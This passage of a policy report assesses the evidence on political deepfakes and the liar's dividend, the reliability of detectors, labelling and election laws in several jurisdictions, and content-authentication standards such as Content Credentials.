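Few viewers would mistake a Halloween sketch for a recording, but they may still accept the claim it illustrates. The Tasmanian minister Eric Abetz posted AI-generated content showing a child upset about a cancelled nativity play, to support the premier's claim that a school was removing all references to Christmas. The Point calls that claim erroneous, and proving that the child was AI-generated would not have corrected it.

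No study has shown that a deepfake decided an election. Łabuz and Nehring (2024) examined deepfakes reported in 11 countries that held elections in 2023 or had campaigns under way, and judged that none had been decisive. They added that this "does not mean no effect at all", and saw signs of weaker trust in information, politics and the media.

During Ireland's presidential election campaign in October 2025, a forged news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and claimed that officials had cancelled the vote because another candidate had won by default. Connolly publicly condemned it two days before polling day and complained to the platforms and the Electoral Commission. Some platforms removed it. She won with about 63% of the vote.

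Connolly's win doesn't show that the fake had no effect. If it had kept one in a hundred of her supporters at home, she would still have won easily. Nor does a candidate's defeat show that a fake worked. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but it might have done so without the recording.

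Opinion polls are too imprecise to settle the question. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the margin on the change between two such polls is more than four. The number of people needed in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the candidate's support. With p at 50% and d at one point, n comes to about 39,000. Even two polls of that size could not separate the deepfake from everything else that happened in the same week, because nobody chooses at random which voters see it. A shift of much less than a point can decide a marginal seat. Large effects are another matter. If fakes regularly cost candidates ten points, ordinary polls would have picked it up by now.

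Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing who sees the fake. Dan (2025), another study that Roth and Gotsis describe, used deepfake videos that implicated innocent politicians in scandals over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged the politicians' reputations, but journalistic fact-checks greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. Deepfakes can therefore hurt a candidate, at least among people who have just watched one in a study. We don't yet know how often that happens in a real campaign, where voters see many other things as well.

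Australia's electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that AI is "a new threat that amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity", as reported in The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026). Apart from the word "new", this is close to the brief's thesis. Pope's commission has also said there is no evidence so far that AI has determined an election result. Both statements can be true because Pope was speaking about misinformation, foreign interference and threats against political figures, which can all do harm without changing who wins.

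### The liar's dividend

Smith and Mansted saw that a person could exploit deepfakes without making one, by pointing out that they exist. But they used the term "liar's dividend" for a different idea, that efforts to debunk falsehoods can make it harder "for audiences to trust all sources of information". The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term, used it to mean that someone caught by real evidence can dismiss it as fake, and that this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns about deepfakes.

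The two ideas are related, since people learn from every well-publicised debunking that fakes exist, but they lead to different predictions. If the brief is right, trust should fall across the board, even if nobody is lying. Chesney and Citron predict that particular denials will work, which could happen even if general trust in the news held steady.

The brief's main example, from Gabon, is closer to Chesney and Citron's version. President Ali Bongo had been largely out of public view since falling ill in October 2018. A video address released on 31 December was meant to show that he was well, but his opponents dismissed it as a deepfake. A week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. The video was genuine and no debunking had come before it, but people rejected it because they knew that fakes were possible. The match is not exact, because Bongo's opponents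 were not dodging blame for anything and some may have believed what they said.

Smith and Mansted wrote only that the allegation "may have played a role" in the coup attempt, and their caution was justified. The soldiers' leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said on state radio that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, but a real video of a visibly sick president would have been enough to do that.

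Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested Chesney and Citron's prediction in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents and rallied supporters. Others saw an apology or no response.

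When the scandal came as text, the false denials raised support for the politician by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations. If support followed a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th or 58th. Denial worked better than apologising or staying silent. Denial largely failed when the scandal came as video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

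In these experiments, the liar's dividend appeared mostly with written reports, which politicians could dismiss as invented long before anyone could fake a video. Chesney and Citron were worried about recordings, which participants tended to believe. That may have changed, because a draft of the paper was already public in August 2023, well before the release of video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2.

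Other research gives the brief's version some support. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people spot fakes and made them more likely to think real videos were fake. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. Debunking a particular fake differs from giving a general warning, however, and Dan's fact-checks did more good than harm to the politicians concerned.

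People now often dismiss real images of war as fake. Fact-checkers writing for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found social media users doing this during the fighting between Iran and Israel in June 2025. In 2026, after air strikes on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake picture of the damage. The picture was real, but for hours answers from Grok, X's chatbot, wrongly described it as old, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Iran's embassy in Austria added to the confusion by posting an AI-generated image of a blood-spattered schoolbag.

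The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had a similar problem. Early in the war, his official account posted a video in which an AI-generated voice made him appear to speak Farsi. Later in March, viewers mistook a genuine video of him for a fake, and he had to post another to prove he was alive.

Trump was right that the burning aircraft carrier was fake. But he also said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters, in a report carried by StratNews Global, noted that it had verified images of Iranian boats loaded with explosives, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra. The denial is equally convenient whether Trump was lying or had stopped believing what he saw, and outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

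## The recommendations and what became of them

Smith and Mansted ended with nine recommendations for governments to carry out with industry. Governments and companies have since acted on most of them in some form. Many other people were asking for the same things, though, and there is no good evidence that the brief led to any of these actions.

| Group | Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
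|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fund detection research and help governments, media and fact-checkers use the tools | Under way; British election officials set up a pilot for the 2026 Scottish and Welsh elections, and the BBC is building its own tools |
| Detection | Require platforms to detect and label deepfakes | Law in China and India, partly so in the EU, voluntary in Australia |
| Behaviour | Support trusted news providers | Public funding continues, but Australia's Human Rights Commission still lists it as a critical need |
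| Behaviour | Support transparency bodies | Mixed; Australia's electoral commission created a Defending Democracy Unit, while Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States |
| Behaviour | Expand verified accounts, with stringent checks | Reversed on X, which sells its tick; Meta sells one too but checks identity documents |
| Behaviour | Set up protocols for official messages in a crisis | Partial; Australia has been building a system that sends emergency warnings to every phone in an area |
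| Behaviour | Create "firebreaks" for sensitive periods | An older broadcast blackout remains; South Australia and NSW have banned some election deepfakes |
| Authentication | Support research into authentication | Industry has produced an open standard, Content Credentials |
| Authentication | Introduce common standards for watermarks and chain of custody | Marking is compulsory in China, India and the EU; Australia has voluntary guidance |

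### Detectors and the people who can use them

Smith and Mansted said that detectors were losing the "arms race" with sophisticated forgers, yet they wanted governments to make platforms use them. Both positions can be right, because an unreliable tool is still useful to someone who has time to check its results. A court can ask for the original file, call an expert and adjourn, but a voter who sees a clip on the morning of an election cannot. Smith and Mansted therefore expected detectors to be most valuable to courts, police, governments and large companies, and claimed only that consistent labelling on platforms "may help".

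Recent tests justify their pessimism about detection tools. In 2025 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea assessed 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, ran open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. They scored each detector on the chance that it rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

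A British government report of March 2026, which Roth and Gotsis summarise, blamed a shortage of good training data and inconsistent ways of measuring success. It also noted that developers claim high accuracy without independent evaluation.

Untrained people do poorly too. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. In a Microsoft experiment published in 2025, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of real and AI-generated images and got 62% right. Microsoft's own detector scored above 95%, but the company was testing its own product on still images, so the result is weak evidence of how well detection works on video outside a test. Some people seem to know their limits. AAP's *Aussies worry about harmful deepfakes but share anyway* reported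 an Adobe survey of more than 1,000 Australian voters in which 12% were very confident they could spot a deepfake and another 40% were somewhat confident.

Most of what platforms scan is real, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag more genuine items than fakes. The brief did not mention this problem. In an invented example, a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If a platform runs it on 100,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are fake, it flags 900 fakes and 4,950 genuine items, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. If a court runs it on 100 disputed recordings, half of them fake, only about 5% of its flags are wrong. The large share of genuine uploads makes automatic labelling on platforms riskier than Smith and Mansted suggested. A false label on a genuine recording would give a liar the excuse that Chesney and Citron warned of.

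The brief overstated the risk of debunking false content. It said research suggested that debunking can "backfire" by spreading or legitimising the content, but it cited a law paper by Chesney and Citron, not an experiment. Better evidence already existed. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), online since 2018, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that made false beliefs stronger. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) then tested the case closest to the brief's warning, in which a correction introduces a falsehood to people who have never heard it. Results varied between their three experiments, but overall the corrections did not leave people believing the falsehood more than a control group did. Fear of a backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold a correction, although corrections can still fail in other ways, such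 as arriving late or reaching the wrong audience.

### Who has to label

China has the most detailed labelling rules. Since September 2025, AI services have had to add a visible label to much of the content they generate and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If they don't find one, they must mark the item as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it synthetic, and as suspected of being AI-generated when they only detect traces of AI. This graded wording is sensible because detectors are unreliable.

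India's rules, in force since February 2026, require prominent labels and lasting metadata on synthetic audio and visual material. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether an item is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. The same amendments cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three, which leaves them little time to question a bad order.

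Under the EU's AI Act, developers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic output, and anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose it. Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, though lawmakers agreed to give developers of generators already on the market until December to add the marks. Roth and Gotsis point out that the disclosure duty exempts people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, which may weaken it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so.

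All these systems work best when people comply. A forger can use an open model that adds no mark and then lie to the platform, which can then rely only on its detector.

Australia relies on voluntary measures. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025) advises businesses to use visible labels, watermarks and metadata, preferably in combination, and warns that these methods "are not failsafe". Platforms also have a code on misinformation, which the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) monitors. ACMA's August 2025 report, which covered only 2024, found that signatories were generally deploying systems to detect and label AI-generated misinformation. Per Capita, a think tank, had told a Senate committee that the code was ineffectual. In November 2024 the federal government abandoned a bill that would have given ACMA stronger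 powers over platforms.

### Verified accounts

Smith and Mansted wanted platforms to verify more accounts, after stringent checks, so that users could judge who was speaking. At the time, Twitter gave its blue tick to notable accounts whose identity it had confirmed. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it sold the tick to subscribers and, in 2023, removed most of the old ticks. More accounts could get a tick, but readers could no longer learn much from it about who owned an account. The accounts that spread the fake Pentagon picture benefited from this.

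In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its verification tick. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. X challenged the decision in court.

Meta's paid verification scheme, which it launched first in Australia and New Zealand in 2023, follows the brief more closely because subscribers must provide government identification. Even a strict check confirms only the account holder's name, not their honesty, and it would not have stopped the hackers who took over the Associated Press account in 2013.

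The brief also called for public awareness campaigns, and the evidence on whether they work is mixed. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment in which a third of participants received written information about deepfakes, a third played an interactive game about spotting them, and the rest received nothing. Both kinds of training made people find a deepfake less credible. But participants then saw only deepfakes, so the training may also have made them doubt real videos, a side effect that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found with warnings.

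### Firebreaks and election law

In the brief, a firebreak is a rule for moments when nobody has time to check whether content is genuine. Its example was a media blackout in the hours before an election. Australia already had a similar rule, which the brief did not mention. The Broadcasting Services Act 1992 bans election advertising on television and radio from the end of the Wednesday before polling day until the polls close on Saturday.

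The blackout's great advantage is that nobody has to decide whether an advertisement is true or how it was made. But it covers only broadcast advertising, and a forger would now post online. Early voting in federal elections can also start up to 12 days before polling day, so many people vote before the blackout begins.

NSW instead introduced two offences in March 2026. They apply from the issue of the writ until 6 pm on election day, and they cover the internet.

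| | Section 189A | Section 189B |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Publishing AI-generated electoral material that shows a real person doing something they did not do | Publishing AI-generated electoral material whose invented person, event or place a reasonable person would take for real, unless it carries a statement that it is digitally generated |
| Consent as a defence | Yes, if the person depicted agreed in writing | No |
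| Defence for people who had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known it broke the law | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum for an individual | A$6,600, six months in prison, or both | A$2,200, six months in prison, or both |
| Maximum for an organisation | A$33,000 | A$11,000 |

Both offences exempt cartoons and animated drawings. They apply only where AI substantially generated or significantly altered the material, so neither would cover a video slowed by hand, like the one of Nancy Pelosi. They also bring back the problem a firebreak is supposed to avoid, because someone has to establish that AI made the clip, and a prosecution may come long after the votes are counted. South Korea enforced its ban on campaign deepfakes faster. The ban covered the 90 days before the April 2024 election, and officials identified 388 violations and had them taken down, according to *Impacts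 of AI on democracy*, an Australian Senate committee's 2024 review of the evidence. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the committee that this depended on a well-resourced regulator and close contact with platforms as well as on the law.

South Australia acted before NSW, adding section 115B in 2024. The section bans AI-generated election advertisements that show a real person doing something they did not do, with fines of up to A$5,000 for individuals and A$10,000 for companies. Region (2025) reported that the Australian Capital Territory was keeping only a "watching brief", partly because a minister feared that any law would soon be out of date.

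The main objection to these laws is constitutional. Australia has no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the Constitution. A law that burdens this freedom is invalid unless it has a legitimate purpose and is reasonably appropriate and adapted to achieving it. The NSW opposition argued that the new offences would fail this test and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government rejected the amendment, saying the bill was already narrow enough to protect satire and robust debate.

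Section 189A looks vulnerable here because labelling the content is not a defence. Victorian Labor's Halloween advertisement about its opponents would probably be an offence in a NSW campaign unless they had consented in writing. In a 2021 article that Roth and Gotsis discuss, Andrew Ray proposed a narrower offence, limited to altered images that are materially inaccurate or misleading, with a defence for labelled comedy and satire. Section 189B is easier to justify because it lets people publish what they like if they say how they made it. The 2027 state election will be the first general test of both sections.

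Federal law has hardly changed. In October 2024 the Senate committee advised the government to consider rules for AI developers and platforms, and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the election due by 2028. The next month the government introduced a bill to ban misleading depictions of candidates in paid election advertising, with penalties of up to A$330,000 and an exemption for satire. Parliament never debated it, and it lapsed in March 2025.

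Jeff Pope, the electoral commissioner, explained the resulting gap at his October 2026 hearing. The Queenslander reported that his agency can act on a deepfake of a minister giving false instructions for filling in a ballot paper, because that misleads people about how to vote, but has no power to stop one of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash. Pope suggested a legal duty to label deepfakes but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication. He also said that making the agency judge more content would risk its reputation for impartiality.

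His agency, the Australian Electoral Commission, had already begun consulting on labels. Its discussion paper, *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026), issued that September, invited submissions until 12 October on changes that might include labelling deepfakes. The determination sets out how campaigners must identify themselves, and the commissioner can amend it without a new Act. But it covers only paid advertisements, printed items such as leaflets, and material from parties, candidates and other registered campaigners. It would usually not cover a private person who posts a deepfake without paying to promote it. A federal labelling rule would therefore restrain the parties, whose AI advertisements are mostly jokes and attacks, more than anonymous forgers.

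### Signing what is real

The brief's last proposal was to mark legitimate content as authentic instead of trying to catch every fake. The main system for doing this is Content Credentials, an open standard from a coalition that Adobe helped found.

When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it records details such as the time and the device. It computes a hash of the image, a number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The camera puts the hash and the details into a statement and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. It attaches a certificate in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a particular company or person.

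To check the picture, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. A mismatch means the image has changed since signing. The software then uses the public key to test the signature, which only the holder of the private key could have made, and checks that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and was valid at the time of signing. If an editor crops the picture with compatible software, the program adds a new signed statement that refers to the old one. These statements form a history of changes, much like the "chain-of-custody" proposed in the brief.

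A valid credential does not prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. Most genuine pictures have no credential, so a missing one does not mean that a picture is fake. The system also depends on the devices that hold the signing keys. In 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a user found that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not captured.

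Privacy is another difficulty, because the most useful details are often personal. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends generally obscuring metadata such as an author's name or the creation date. A war photographer may have good reason to follow that advice, but each deletion leaves viewers less to check.

Smith and Mansted expected encryption and blockchain to do this. Content Credentials use a related form of cryptography, digital signing, which leaves the picture readable by everyone, whereas encryption would hide it. They don't need a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. Putting a picture's hash on a blockchain would show that the picture existed by a certain date, but not who took it or whether its description was true. Without a blockchain, people have to trust the authorities that issue certificates. Adobe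 had announced its authenticity project in November 2019, five months before the brief appeared, but the brief did not mention it.

Many of the tools people use to make content now support the standard. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that support it, Google's Pixel 10 phone signs its photographs by default, and OpenAI attaches credentials to generated images and video. But the information often doesn't get past the first platform, although an Adobe executive told the Senate committee that it would "travel with the content". In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with credentials to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. In a larger audit that year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on major platforms and found that about 30% received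 a correct label.

An invisible watermark is more durable because it sits in the pixels or sound and can survive when a platform discards the metadata. Google's tool used one to identify the fake satellite picture of the radar in Qatar. But a watermark only helps if someone runs the right detector, which casual viewers won't do. Determined people can also degrade watermarks, and the Tech Council of Australia warned the Senate committee that bad actors might create false ones.

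In November 2026 the Australian Human Rights Commission published *Breaking Trust*, a report recommending labels, metadata standards and media literacy. Watson (2026), in *Human Rights Commission concerned over A.I deepfakes*, reports its warning that synthetic media threatens democracy, fuels discrimination and undermines public trust online. Smith and Mansted barely considered discrimination in the 2020 brief, but they proposed similar remedies. According to the Commission's *Australian Human Rights Assessment 2026 Fact Sheets* (2026), Australia still relies mainly on voluntary industry codes to deal with misinformation. In 2024 the Commission urged the Senate committee to adopt watermarks for AI-generated content "as a priority", but Australia still has no general law that requires them.
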